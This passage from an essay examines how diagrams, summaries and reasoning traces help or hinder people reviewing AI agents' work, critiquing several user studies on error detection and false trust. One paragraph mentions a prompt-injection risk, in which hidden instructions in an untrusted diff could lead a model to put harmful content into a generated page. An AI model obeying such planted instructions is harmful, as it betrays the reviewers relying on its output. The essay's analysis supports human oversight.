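The quiz is the most direct check on the reader that any of these engineers describes. But it tests whether the reader understands the model's explanation of the change, and that explanation may be wrong. Suppose the page says that refunds of 500 dollars or more need approval, but the code lets a 500-dollar refund through. The quiz will probably accept "500 dollars or more" as correct, so a reader could score five out of five and be confident but wrong about what the code does.

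The quizzes have had simpler problems too. One user commented on the prompt's page that the correct answer was always the longest, so people could pass without reading the questions. Another found that the correct answer was usually the second option. A third rewrote the prompt to shuffle the answers and keep them similar in length. These flaws are easy to fix, but they show that a passing score isn't always evidence of understanding.

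Litt also asks agents for what he calls micro-worlds, small programs that let him explore how something works. While writing an interpreter for the programming language Prolog, he had Claude build a viewer that displayed the interpreter's state at each step. Claude also wrote a script to move his website to a new framework. The script seemed to work, but he couldn't get a feel for what it did, so he asked for a version that he could run one step at a time, with the old and new sites side by side.

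A model wrote both tools, but what they displayed came from running software, so they are closer to computed diagrams than to an agent's drawing of what it thinks the code does. If the refund code had a viewer like this and someone ran a 600-dollar refund through it, the viewer would show the payment before the request for approval, whatever the agent had intended. The viewer could have bugs too, and it would show only the cases someone tried.

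### Sequence diagrams before the code

Some engineers use more conventional drawings, such as sequence diagrams. Karl Matthias keeps one in the plan and has an agent with a cleared context compare it with the plan's text. The agent starts without the earlier conversation, so it can't use that to fill gaps in the plan. If a refund plan put payment first in the text and approval first in the diagram, the comparison could expose the conflict before anyone wrote code, but it couldn't show that the finished code would follow either one.

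Zarar Siddiqi, an engineering leader and consultant in Toronto, uses a sequence diagram once the code exists. In *Animate the change before reviewing it*, Siddiqi (2026) says that reading the diff of a large pull request gave him "too much detail too early". He didn't have the whole system in his head, so he wanted a map of the relevant part first. He wrote `flow-video`, a set of instructions that an agent follows to turn a pull request or unfinished changes into a video. The video starts with a sequence diagram, then zooms in on each call to show its function names, its inputs and what it returns.

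His example is a feature in which performers answer a booker's questions when they claim a spot on a show. He watches the video before reading the diff, to help him decide what to look at next. One of his questions is whether the changes are in the right modules. To answer it, he would still need a list of changed files, since a sequence diagram can leave out a file like `login.py`.

### Objections and replies

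Much of the argument about Shihipar's essay was about editing. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Using Claude Code* worried that people would stop writing specifications with the model, because HTML is much harder to edit by hand than Markdown. Shihipar's answer is to have the model build a small editor when he needs one, as he did for the chart rules. This works well for a long list of settings but seems excessive for changing one sentence.

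Miessler (2026), in *Text is Thought, and Thought is Holy*, thinks that writing and editing plain text forces people to think clearly, and that a model's polished page distances them from their own idea. He proposes keeping two linked files. People and agents would edit the Markdown file, which remains authoritative, and a script would generate a web page from it after every change.

Miessler's approach of having two files would also make versions easier to compare, because a diff of the Markdown file would show exactly what changed in the plan. If someone changes one word, the diff shows one changed line. A new version of a web page may also have different tags, colours and coordinates, so the change that matters is harder to find. Shihipar admits that this is one of HTML's biggest drawbacks. Litt's prompt avoids the issue by having each page saved outside the project, with the date in its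 name, but then the project has no record of the explanation that a reviewer relied on.

The extra tokens a web page needs are a weaker objection than they used to be. Willison had preferred Markdown since the days when GPT-4 could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, but Shihipar's essay made him reconsider. Shihipar says that a web page takes two to four times as long to generate as Markdown, but that the extra tokens are barely noticeable when the model can handle a million. Someone still has to pay for those tokens, and Anthropic sells them, which is another reason to want evidence from outside the company.

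InfoQ notes that critics of HTML also raise security concerns. Unlike a plain text file, a web page can run code when someone opens it. A commenter on *Explain Diff* pointed out that a diff from an untrusted project might contain hidden instructions that could lead the model to put something harmful in the page. The commenter suggested telling the model to treat the diff purely as data, but wasn't sure how well this would work.

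The objection most relevant to oversight is that a web page can look more finished than the thinking behind it. Vo, who is otherwise enthusiastic, warns that people can miss weak reasoning behind an attractive page unless someone questions its assumptions. The attention argument partly answers this, because nobody can challenge a plan they haven't read. But readers also need some idea of what should be on the page. When Willison tried the method on code that exploits a security flaw in Linux, GPT-5.5 produced a neatly styled page with a summary, numbered steps and a table. He thought it was pretty good, but wished he had asked the model to focus on the exploit instead of the Python code around it. He could tell the emphasis was wrong because he already knew which part he wanted to understand.

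## Do readers find more errors when reasoning is shown as a graph?

The engineers don't say how many faults they caught or missed, so their accounts can't show whether a drawing improves a review. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They gave university students solutions to school mathematics problems, most of them with a planted mistake, and compared plain text with three interactive formats, one of which was a node-link diagram.

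Students who saw the diagram identified the exact wrong step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for those who read plain text. But the diagram came with several other aids, and students who had similar aids without a diagram did nearly as well.

### How the researchers made the four formats

The problems came from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school math word problems. The researchers chose problems with solutions of four to seven steps, because errors in shorter solutions might be too easy to find and longer solutions might tire the reader.

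Claude 3.7 Sonnet first turned each problem and its solution into text with labels for the facts in the question, each step of the reasoning, the formulas and calculations, the variables and the final answer. A second call to a language model then put this text into a fixed template, one for each format. The researchers prepared 500 solutions in four formats, making 2,000 web pages in total, before any student took part.

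The plain text version gives the steps as ordinary paragraphs. Interactive text splits them into blocks that appear one at a time, with buttons to move forward and back. The pseudo-code version shows each step as a line resembling code, next to a panel that tracks the value of each variable. The graph runs from left to right, with quantities as nodes, operations as edges, and some text underneath.

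The labels are a sensible precaution, meant to keep the steps and the mistake the same in all four versions. If a model wrote a paragraph and then drew a graph separately, it might make a mistake in only one of them, and the comparison would no longer be about the format.

However, one of the labels identified the incorrect step, so the second call received that information too. A model given the mistake's location might correct it or make it more noticeable while filling in the template. The templates limit such changes, but a person would need to compare the finished pages with the labelled text to rule them out.

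### A bathroom floor as a graph

The study's project page (2026) has a small example. A bathroom is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, each tile is 6 inches across, and the question asks for the area in square feet. In Mermaid's notation, the graph of the solution would be:

```
flowchart LR
    A[Width 60 in] -->|÷ 12| B[Width 5 ft]
    C[Length 120 in] -->|÷ 12| D[Length 10 ft]
    B -->|×| E[Area 50 sq ft]
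    D -->|×| E
```

The width and the length each have their own branch, and the branches meet at the area. In the study's version, a reader can also drag the nodes.

Suppose the solution left out the length conversion and multiplied 5 feet by 120 inches to get 600 square feet. In a paragraph, "the area is 5 × 120 = 600 square feet" reads smoothly, and the arithmetic is correct. The graph would show two nodes for the width leading to the area but only one for the length, so a reader might notice the missing node without doing any arithmetic.

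The graph would be much less useful if the solution misread 10 tiles as 12. The width would then be 72 inches, or 6 feet, and the area 60 square feet. Every calculation after the misreading would be correct, and the graph would have its usual shape. This graph starts with the width in inches, so no edge shows the number of tiles being multiplied by their size. A reader could still catch the mistake without the graph's help, because the problem summary beside it lists the width as 10 tiles of 6 inches each.

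### What the students did

The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and randomly assigned each to one format. They dropped four whose average time per question was under 20 seconds or over 400, which left 125. The students worked in a classroom, using a web browser, with no time limit. Each judged ten solutions. One was correct, and the other nine each had a different type of mistake. If students thought a solution was wrong, they also had to enter the number of the wrong step.

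Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had defined the same nine types of error in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* to test how well models find them. The types include a wrong calculation, a number miscopied from the question, a wrong operator, an invented fact and a missing step. To make the test, the researchers had GPT-4 change one step of a correct solution and carry the wrong value through the later steps. In one problem, someone sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The altered solution gives 48 ÷ 2 as 12 instead of 24, so the total becomes 60 instead of 72.

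Human checkers judged that 92.5% of a sample of 180 altered solutions followed the rules. But at least one of the examples used to guide GPT-4 contains an extra clue. The example of an invented fact adds a 20-minute traffic delay that isn't in the question, but it also gives the total time as both 168 and 188 minutes in the same sentence. A reader could spot that contradiction without noticing the invented delay. If the solutions shown to students had similar slips, some errors were easier to find than the researchers intended, whatever the format.

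These were the average results for each format:

| Format | Judged correctly | Named the wrong step | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The graph scored best on every measure. Zhou and colleagues report that readers identified the step containing the error more accurately with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text, by a statistically significant margin. No two formats differed significantly in time, so the experiment doesn't support the project page's claim of "10.5% faster verification" with the graph.

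### When nine solutions out of ten are wrong

The first column of results is hard to interpret because so few of the solutions were correct. A student who marked all ten solutions incorrect without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any of the four groups.

Greater suspicion alone could explain the whole gap in scores between plain text and the graph, even if the graph didn't help students tell good reasoning from bad. Students who rejected about 79% of solutions at random would have scored roughly the same as the plain text group, and those who rejected about 95% at random would have matched the graph group.

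The graph group almost certainly rejected more of the faulty solutions than the plain-text group. The plain-text group caught at most 82% of them, and that assumes everyone in it wrongly rejected the one correct solution. The graph group caught at least 84%, the figure if everyone in it accepted the correct solution. But this doesn't show whether the graph group was better at spotting errors or just more inclined to reject solutions.

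Localisation is the better measure because a reader can suspect an error without knowing which step is wrong. A reader who rejected everything and then guessed among four to seven steps would be right 14% to 25% of the time, and all four groups did far better than that.

Li and colleagues' tests of language models show that a model can score well at detecting errors but poorly at locating them. They asked models to find the first wrong step in altered GSM8K solutions. The small model LLaMA-2-7B did almost as well as GPT-4 at detection, declaring 91% of the solutions wrong compared with GPT-4's 95%. But it correctly identified the first wrong step in only 18% of the solutions, compared with 84% for GPT-4.

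Localisation has its own weakness when the mistake is a missing step. In an example from Li and his colleagues, a solution fails to convert two hours into 120 minutes, and later adds the 2 to a number of minutes. They place the error at the later addition, step 4. A reader who answered "step 2", where the conversion should have been, would also have understood the problem. If Zhou and his colleagues scored such cases the same way, they marked some good answers as wrong. Only one of the nine error types involves a missing step, so this probably had little effect on the averages.

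Because each student saw only one correct solution, the study also provides little evidence about false alarms. If the groups were of similar size, each format's false alarm rate would be estimated from about 31 judgements, and the estimate could easily be off by more than ten percentage points. An appendix charts students' results on the correct solutions, but its significance tests cover only the nine types of error.

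False alarms would matter far more in ordinary use, where most of a model's work is correct. Suppose one reader, Anna, rejects 80% of faulty solutions and 10% of correct ones, while another, Ben, rejects every faulty solution but also 40% of the correct ones. If nine in ten solutions are faulty, as in the experiment, Ben judges 96% of them correctly and Anna 81%. If only one in ten is faulty, Anna scores 89% and Ben 64%, and most of the solutions Ben rejects are correct. The format that scores best in an experiment with mostly faulty solutions could therefore do worse in practice.

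A format can also make people more trusting. Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust*, found that reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made people more likely to accept a model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This would look like a benefit in a test where nearly all the answers were correct, and like serious harm in one where nearly all were wrong. With equal numbers of each, the two effects would roughly cancel out, and the score would show that people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Of the formats they tried, only one that gave arguments both for and against the answer improved that ability.

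### Was it the graph?

All three interactive formats had features that the plain text lacked. They showed the question on the left and the reasoning on the right, so readers didn't have to scroll between them. They also had a short summary of the important quantities, a consistent colour for each variable, and buttons for moving through the reasoning. A student in the graph group could have found an error using any of these features, or by reading the text under the drawing.

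Interactive text is a useful comparison because it has these aids but no graph. Localisation rose from 66.1% with plain text to 79.3% with interactive text, which is more than two thirds of the gain from plain text to the graph. The remaining 5.9 percentage points could be due to the graph, but the differences among the three interactive formats weren't significant, so chance is also a reasonable explanation.

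The graph may still have helped, because a study of this size would probably miss an effect of six points. If students' localisation scores typically differ from their group's average by 20 points, which is a guess, the researchers would need about 180 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference. That is more students than the whole experiment had.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the graph helped by turning text into a spatial layout, which makes the logic easier to follow. This is plausible, and the missing conversion in the bathroom example shows how it might work. But their design can't separate the effect of the layout from the effects of the graph's other features. It also can't show that interactivity was responsible, because the colours and summary would work just as well on paper.

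A better test would compare text and graphs, each with and without the extra aids. If readers found more errors with the plain graph than with the plain text, the graph itself would be helping. If only the versions with aids did well, adding a summary and some colour to the text would be simpler than drawing a graph. This matters to people who supervise coding agents, because a model can add a short list of requirements to the top of a plan much more easily than it can draw the plan accurately.

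Students rated the graph highly, but their ratings don't show that they preferred it to plain text. The project page lists a 91% satisfaction rating for the graph, and Zhou and his colleagues conclude that users prefer the interactive formats. However, each student used only one format, so none of them compared the graph with plain text. Other formats also scored higher than the graph on some questions. Pseudo-code scored highest for engagement, and interactive text was the format students most wanted to use for studying mathematics.

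### A repeated number in the statistics

The reported statistics also have a problem. The researchers compared the four groups using a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks everyone's results together and checks whether some groups rank higher than chance would explain. They report the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for judging correctness, for naming the wrong step and for time.

Three different measurements are very unlikely to give the same value to two decimal places, so at least two of the three values are presumably copying errors. The result for time is the most doubtful, because the slowest and fastest groups differed by less than seven seconds on average, while times within each of those two groups had a standard deviation of about 41 seconds. No comparison between two formats found a significant difference in time either, though a test across all four groups can sometimes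 detect a difference that pairwise comparisons miss.

The claim about localisation depends more on the separate comparisons with plain text. Mann–Whitney tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, gave p-values of 0.045 for interactive text, 0.021 for pseudo-code and below 0.001 for the graph.

One of these also has a visible error. The Mann–Whitney test pairs every student in one group with every student in the other and counts the pairs in which the student from the first group did better, counting each tie as half. The total must therefore be a whole number or end in .5, but the researchers report 300.8 for interactive text.

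This may be a typing mistake, but the p-value for interactive text is 0.045, so close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 that a small correction could make the result non-significant. The comparison between the graph and plain text is more reliable. Its p-value is far below the cut-off, its test statistic is at least possible, and the gap of 19 percentage points is large. Correcting the numbers would be unlikely to remove the gap, although only the original data can confirm that.

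### Which errors the graph helped with

The refund example suggested that a diagram would help with some faults and not others. Zhou and colleagues looked for such a pattern by comparing the four formats on each of the nine types of error. They found no significant difference for any type, though the interactive formats tended to score higher. They take this to mean that the benefits extend across types of error.

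That conclusion is too strong. Each student saw only one error of each type, so these comparisons again involve roughly 31 judgements per format. Even if the graph raised detection of one type from 73% to 86%, the same as the overall gap, a comparison with so few judgements would usually miss it. The result is equally compatible with the graph helping by the same amount for every error type and with it helping a great deal with missing steps but not at all with miscopied numbers.

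The difference matters to anyone deciding when to ask for a drawing. In the earlier tests, models caught some types of error more often than others. Li and colleagues found that, on average over four tasks, GPT-4 recognised at least 93% of the faulty solutions for eight of the error types, but only 68% when the mistake was a wrong calculation. People may miss different types of error, but a reader checking a graph labelled "÷ 12" still has to do the division.

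### From school problems to an agent's work

GSM8K problems are meant for children, but every student in the experiment had taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch but argue that checking a solution is a different task from producing one. They compare the students to code reviewers and the model to the programmer. They expect the same design principles to help in other areas, such as spreadsheets and medical diagnosis.

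The comparison with code review is weaker than it sounds. An undergraduate can calculate the area of a bathroom floor in a few seconds, get 50, and know that a solution ending in 60 is wrong without reading the steps. Li and his colleagues' method requires the planted error to change the final answer, so this shortcut would generally work on errors made that way. The student would then only have to find the incorrect step.

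A reviewer of the refund code has no such answer to compare. A graph might help that reviewer more, because there is more structure to keep track of, or less, because the graph would be larger and leave more out. An experiment with seven-step problems provides little evidence for either possibility.

The planted mistakes are also unlike those that supervisors now need to catch. Li and his colleagues noted that GPT-4 had already reached 97% on GSM8K, so a capable model would seldom claim that half of 48 is 12. Planted errors have the advantage that researchers know exactly where they are, but a model's own mistakes may be harder to see, particularly if it misunderstood the request and then reasoned consistently from there.

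The way the graphs were prepared also removed one of the main risks of a model-drawn diagram, that it may not match the work. The drawing model received a finished solution with every step labelled and was asked to display it, including the mistake. An agent that draws its own work has no labelled solution to copy, and may draw what it intended to do rather than what it did, as in the refund example. The experiment measures how well people read a faithful drawing, but does not measure how often a model would produce one.

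## When more structure does not help the reader

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, all four formats displayed the same reasoning. A model can also organise the reasoning itself differently, for instance by writing a plan first or splitting the problem into smaller questions. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of organising reasoning in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, and their readers were best at locating errors in plain step-by-step text.

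None of the six formats was a drawing, and three other recent experiments on how people use a model's explanations didn't include one either. Their results are still relevant to visual summaries, because these also shorten and tidy a model's reasoning.

### Six ways to write out a solution

The researchers had GPT-5 solve each problem using six prompting methods. Suppose a theatre sells 12 tickets at 9 dollars each, then refunds two of them, and the question is how much money it keeps. The six formats would look roughly like this:

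| Format | What the reader would see |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | "90 dollars", with little or no working |
| Plain steps | "12 × 9 = 108. The refunds cost 2 × 9 = 18. 108 − 18 = 90." |
| Majority vote | The most common answer from five attempts, with its reasoning and the level of agreement |
| Plan first | "Find the ticket sales, then subtract the refunds", followed by the calculations |
| Subproblems | "How much did the theatre take? 108. How much did it refund? 18. How much did it keep? 90." |
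| Template | A general method for this type of problem, then the method applied to these numbers |

The problems were school maths, logic puzzles and questions that require facts from several passages of text. The researchers kept a problem only if GPT-5 answered it correctly in all six formats, which left 27 of 140. Without this filter, a format could look good just because the model made fewer mistakes with it. But the filter also removes every problem where the format affects whether the model is right, and a reader may need the most help with those.

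The researchers made 42 faulty solutions to nine of the 27 problems by planting one error in each, either a miscalculation or a false premise, and they checked each one by hand. The maths and logic problems had faulty solutions in all six formats. The fact questions had them in only two, subproblems and templates, where the researchers could change a fact in the solution without also editing the passages.

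Fifty people from university classes completed the study. Each worked on three problems and saw every problem in all six formats, in random order. They picked out the most important steps in one problem, looked for errors in another, and rated how much they would rely on the reasoning in the third. On the error problem, some versions were faulty and others were correct.

### Plain steps, plans and subproblems

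These are the results for the three formats that most participants preferred:

| Format | Named the wrong step | False alarms on correct solutions | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 22% (11 of 50) |
| Plan first | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 26% (13 of 50) |
| Subproblems | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 22% (11 of 50) |

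Readers recognized more than 90% of the faulty solutions as wrong in every format. The formats differed mainly in how often readers could locate the error.

The first column leaves out readers who missed the error or couldn't say where it was. If those cases count as failures, readers found the planted error in 88% of the faulty solutions with plain steps, 50% with a plan and 73% with subproblems. So subproblems did somewhat worse than the table suggests.

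Lim and colleagues emphasise that the formats people preferred also produced more false alarms, but the difference between two false alarms and five could easily be chance. They report no significance tests, but a standard exact test on their counts gives p-values of about 0.4 for the plan and 0.2 for subproblems, each compared with plain steps. The difference in localisation between plain steps and the plan is harder to attribute to chance, with a p-value of about 0.004 on the same test. These p-values are rough because the test treats responses from the same person as independent.

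A more serious problem is that readers saw only six different faulty solutions with plain steps and six with a plan, each set split evenly between maths and logic. One confusing error could therefore explain much of the gap. Answers to a follow-up question about the kind of error are weak evidence for this. Of the 12 readers who found the wrong step in a solution with a plan, none chose the right kind of error, compared with 10 of the 21 who found it in plain steps. The plan may have obscured the kind of error, or those particular errors may have been ambiguous.

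A plan could plausibly make it harder to locate an error. The prompt for this format told GPT-5 to list the important quantities before planning and calculating, so the same number could appear in more than one place. If the list gives 21 tickets instead of 12 and the calculation also uses 21, a reader might reasonably blame either step. A page with a diagram above the full text repeats information in the same way.

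The uneven coverage of errors also affects the comparison. For the fact questions, the plain steps and the plan were always correct. If a third of the participants had these questions, they gave about 17 of the 26 responses to correct solutions with plain steps. The false alarm rate for plain steps would then come mostly from fact questions, while the localisation rate comes entirely from maths and logic. Plain steps and the plan can still be compared fairly in this respect because both had the same gap in coverage, but comparing them with subproblems is less fair.

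### Why a graph could still have helped

These results are compatible with the large advantage Zhou's team found for its graph, because the two experiments changed different things. Zhou's team varied only the display, and the plain text lacked the other versions' summary, colours and buttons. Lim's team displayed all six formats as static text on the same kind of page, but GPT-5 wrote a new solution for each format. A summary of the important quantities could help readers even if a plan before the solution doesn't.

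The baselines also left different amounts of room for improvement. Plain text readers in Zhou's experiment named the wrong step about two thirds of the time, so another format could do much better. Plain text readers in Lim's experiment already scored 95.5%, so another format could have added at most 4.5 points. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, which may be too short for extra organisation to be worth reading.

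Zhou's students saw nine faulty solutions and one correct one, whereas roughly half the solutions in Lim's experiment were faulty. Lim's false alarm rates are imprecise, but they at least measure how readers treat correct work. Zhou and his colleagues say a balanced test would have needed 18 questions, nine correct and nine faulty, and would have tired the students. But they could have shown each student five of each and varied the types of error between students.

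Each student in Zhou's experiment also used one format on ten different problems, while Lim's participants saw one problem six times. Someone who had just read a correct version could spot a changed number in the next by comparing the two, whatever the format. The random order should spread this advantage fairly evenly, but the scores may be higher than for someone who sees only one version, as a person checking an agent's work usually does. On the other hand, Lim's participants could compare every format before choosing a favourite, which Zhou's students couldn't do.

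A model that draws a visual summary also has to pick out the important steps. When the researchers asked people which step contributed most to the answer, agreement was only 0.30 for plain steps, 0.26 for the plan, 0.19 for subproblems and 0.11 for templates, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. If people disagree this much about solutions of about four steps, any selection from a long trace will probably omit something that some readers consider essential.

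Drawing a plan might not have the same effect as writing one. A written plan gives the reader more text, but a diagram might replace some of it, and its layout can show connections that a list of sentences doesn't. Lim's results are still a reason to test such a diagram before assuming it helps.

### What a summary adds to an answer

People who use commercial models often see an answer, a summary of the reasoning or a full reasoning trace, but they rarely choose between prompting methods. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared these three formats in a study of 559 people in the United States, each of whom saw one format. Participants answered ten logical reasoning questions like those in the LSAT, an entrance exam for American law schools. They had to consult a chat assistant at least once per question but could ignore its advice.

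The assistant's own answers were right on five of the ten questions, so anyone who copied them all would have scored five. These were the average results:

| What people saw | Questions answered correctly | Their own estimate | Trust in the assistant (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Full trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |
| Summary with answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |

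People who saw full reasoning traces scored significantly worse than the other two groups, and those who saw summaries scored about as well as those who saw only answers. The researchers had predicted that both kinds of reasoning would improve scores. Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the assistant more.

The result for full traces is hard to interpret because the format wasn't the only difference. The answers and summaries came from GPT-5, but the full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, because GPT-5's full traces aren't available. The researchers chose questions on which the two models did equally well, but one model's wrong answers could still have been more persuasive. People in the full-trace group also had to press a button to see the answer after reading the trace, whereas the summary and answer appeared together.

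The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is more reliable, since GPT-5 produced both. The summary made people trust the assistant slightly more but did not make them better at deciding when to follow it. It may also have slowed them down. Sessions averaged 59 minutes with summaries and 43 with answers alone, although some of the extra time went on rating the reasoning after each question.

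Participants' descriptions of how they used the assistant help explain the scores. In the full-trace group, about 35% relied on it as their main source of answers, and only 21% worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the assistant's. In the summary group, the figures were about 28% and 29%. Some people found the full traces so long that they asked for a shorter version.

Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking users for their own reasoning before showing them the model's. A reviewer of the refund code could write down "approval, payment, email" before opening the agent's sequence diagram, which should make a misplaced arrow easier to notice. But a pause alone may not be enough. The button in the full-trace condition was meant to let people form their own view before seeing the answer, and that group still had the lowest scores.

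The short summary is probably the format in these experiments closest to a visual summary of an agent's work, and its results give reason to doubt that a shorter, more pleasant explanation automatically leads to better decisions. But the summaries were text, and the task was to answer a multiple-choice question rather than to find a fault. A diagram that shows a payment going out before it is approved may give a reviewer something specific to check, which a general summary of an argument doesn't.

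### False trust and arguments on both sides

If an explanation makes people accept more answers, it matters whether those answers are correct. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a person judges correct. If a reviewer approves 20 code changes and 8 of them are faulty, the reviewer's false trust is 40%.

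The researchers gave 125 people eight maths, physics or chemistry problems each, from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. Half of the AI's answers were right, and participants earned a bonus of 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Groups of 25 people each saw a different format:

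| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Explanation of why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The table only partly supports Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive whether or not the answer is right. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. But people who saw full traces accepted many more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. False trust was highest in the answer-only group, although the researchers write that traces and one-sided explanations increased it compared with showing the answer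 alone.

The researchers recommend giving arguments on both sides, and people who saw these accepted the fewest wrong answers. But they judged 60.4% of all answers correctly, the same as the full-trace group. Each format had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the seven-point gap in acceptance between this format and the answer alone could easily be chance. The researchers report no significance tests here either. Arguing both sides is promising, but this experiment is weak evidence that it works.

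In this method, a second model receives the problem and the answer, then writes up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. In one published example, the answer was correct, and the case against it listed mistakes that somebody could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, but didn't identify any in the solution. Such objections might make readers more suspicious of everything, including correct work.

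An objection is more useful when it is specific. Next to a diagram of the refund process, for example, the agent could write that the code may send the money before it checks for approval, and quote the two relevant lines. The reviewer could confirm this in seconds. But if the agent missed the problem, it might write only that payments sometimes fail, which would give the reviewer more to read without helping them find the fault.

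The reader's knowledge also seemed to matter. Among people who said they might be able to solve a problem with more time, those who saw arguments on both sides judged 64% of answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who saw only the answer. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw arguments on both sides did worse, at 62% compared with 80%. These groups were small and participants sorted themselves into them, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds for code, an explanation would be more useful to someone new to a project than to the person who knows it best.

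### When the explanation sounds certain

Much of an explanation's effect may come from how confident it sounds. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people to decide whether to accept a model's answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each participant saw six answers, three with sound reasoning and three with flawed. Some explanations ended with a sentence expressing certainty, some with one expressing doubt, and others with neither.

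People accepted 96% of the answers when the model said it was certain, 91% when it said nothing about certainty and 84% when it expressed doubt. They accepted 94% when the reasoning was sound and 86% when it was flawed. The model's statement about its certainty influenced their decisions at least as much as a flaw in its reasoning did, even though the statement contained no evidence about the question.

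The experiment also compared three ways of presenting the reasoning and found no significant difference between them. All three showed the same text and differed only in whether it appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or when the user clicked a button, so the result doesn't show whether diagrams matter. Only 22 or 23 people saw each version, so the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of timing.

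Accepting an answer with a flawed explanation wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the answer could still be correct. In the published example, the model's answer that Miami isn't on the West Coast is correct, but the flawed explanation places Miami in California before placing it on the Atlantic. The experiment therefore shows what makes people accept an answer, but shows little about what helps them catch a wrong one.

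The results suggest that labels in a visual summary could mislead reviewers. A green tick beside "manager approval" might reassure a reviewer even if the agent never ran that part of the code. This is a guess, because Sun and colleagues tested sentences rather than symbols, but writing what the agent actually checked, such as "tested with a 100-dollar refund", would be an easy way to avoid the risk.

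### Liking a format, feeling confident and finding errors

Sun's participants said they wanted reasoning in separate steps so they could see where it went wrong. Lim's plain steps already met that request, and they seem to work, since readers were very good at finding errors in them.

Other opinions were less reliable. After Lim's participants had seen all six formats, the researchers asked which one made them feel most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning. Sixteen chose the plan, 15 chose subproblems and four chose plain steps, yet readers had located the error in just half of the faulty solutions with a plan. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, five people chose the plan, 13 chose subproblems and ten chose plain steps, which is closer to how they performed. People's opinions may be more useful when the question is about a specific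 task than when it is about confidence or general helpfulness.

Lim and colleagues describe the plan as the most preferred format overall, but it won by only two votes out of 50. Overall preference barely differed between formats whose localisation rates were nearly 40 points apart, so the vote doesn't show that people clearly preferred a format that made them perform worse.

Palod and colleagues asked people whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When people said that a full trace had helped, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. The difference in accuracy probably arose because confusing traces more often led to wrong answers, which made confusion a useful warning sign. It doesn't prove that people became careless when they felt helped.

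If so, tidying up the reasoning could do harm. A model can turn a confused trace into a diagram with five neat boxes, and a reviewer who sees only the diagram won't know that the model changed its answer twice or left a contradiction unresolved. Nobody has tested this with diagrams, but the risk is one reason to keep the original trace available, and perhaps to mark the places where the model was uncertain.

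People are also poor judges of their own performance. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, participants overestimated their scores by about two questions on average, and the scores they expected were almost unrelated to the scores they got. Those who saw reasoning found the assistant more interesting and exciting to use. Participants who rated it higher on these qualities also tended to overestimate themselves more, although this correlation doesn't show that enjoyment was the cause.

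The same researchers asked participants how carefully they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while using AI. Those who reported doing this more were slightly more overconfident, so asking reviewers would be a poor way to learn whether diagrams make them more careful. Confidence in individual answers was a little more informative. People were about five or six points more confident, on a scale from 0 to 100, when they were right than when they were wrong, and neither summaries nor full traces widened that gap. A reviewer who feels sure after looking at a diagram should probably still check the most important lines of code.

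## Whether the arrows in a drawing of reasoning are real

An arrow from one step of reasoning to another means that the second depended on the first, either in the written argument or in how the model reached its answer. In the theatre problem, "108 − 18 = 90" uses the result of "12 × 9 = 108", so an arrow between them describes the argument correctly. But the model might have got 90 another way, such as by multiplying the ten tickets that weren't refunded by 9, and written out the longer version because the prompt asked for steps. The arrow would then be wrong about how the model reached its answer, though the text and diagram would look the same.

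Two research tools, ReTrace and ReasonDiag, turn long reasoning traces into drawings. ReTrace avoids arrows between steps, and ReasonDiag relies on them.

### ReTrace

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for reading DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. A program cuts the trace at every line break and numbers the pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro then sorts consecutive pieces into up to four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking or revising it, and giving the final answer. It divides each phase into smaller groups, such as "Try Alternative" or "Abandonment", and summarises each one. Readers see either coloured blocks or a timeline, and can click through the summaries to the original lines.

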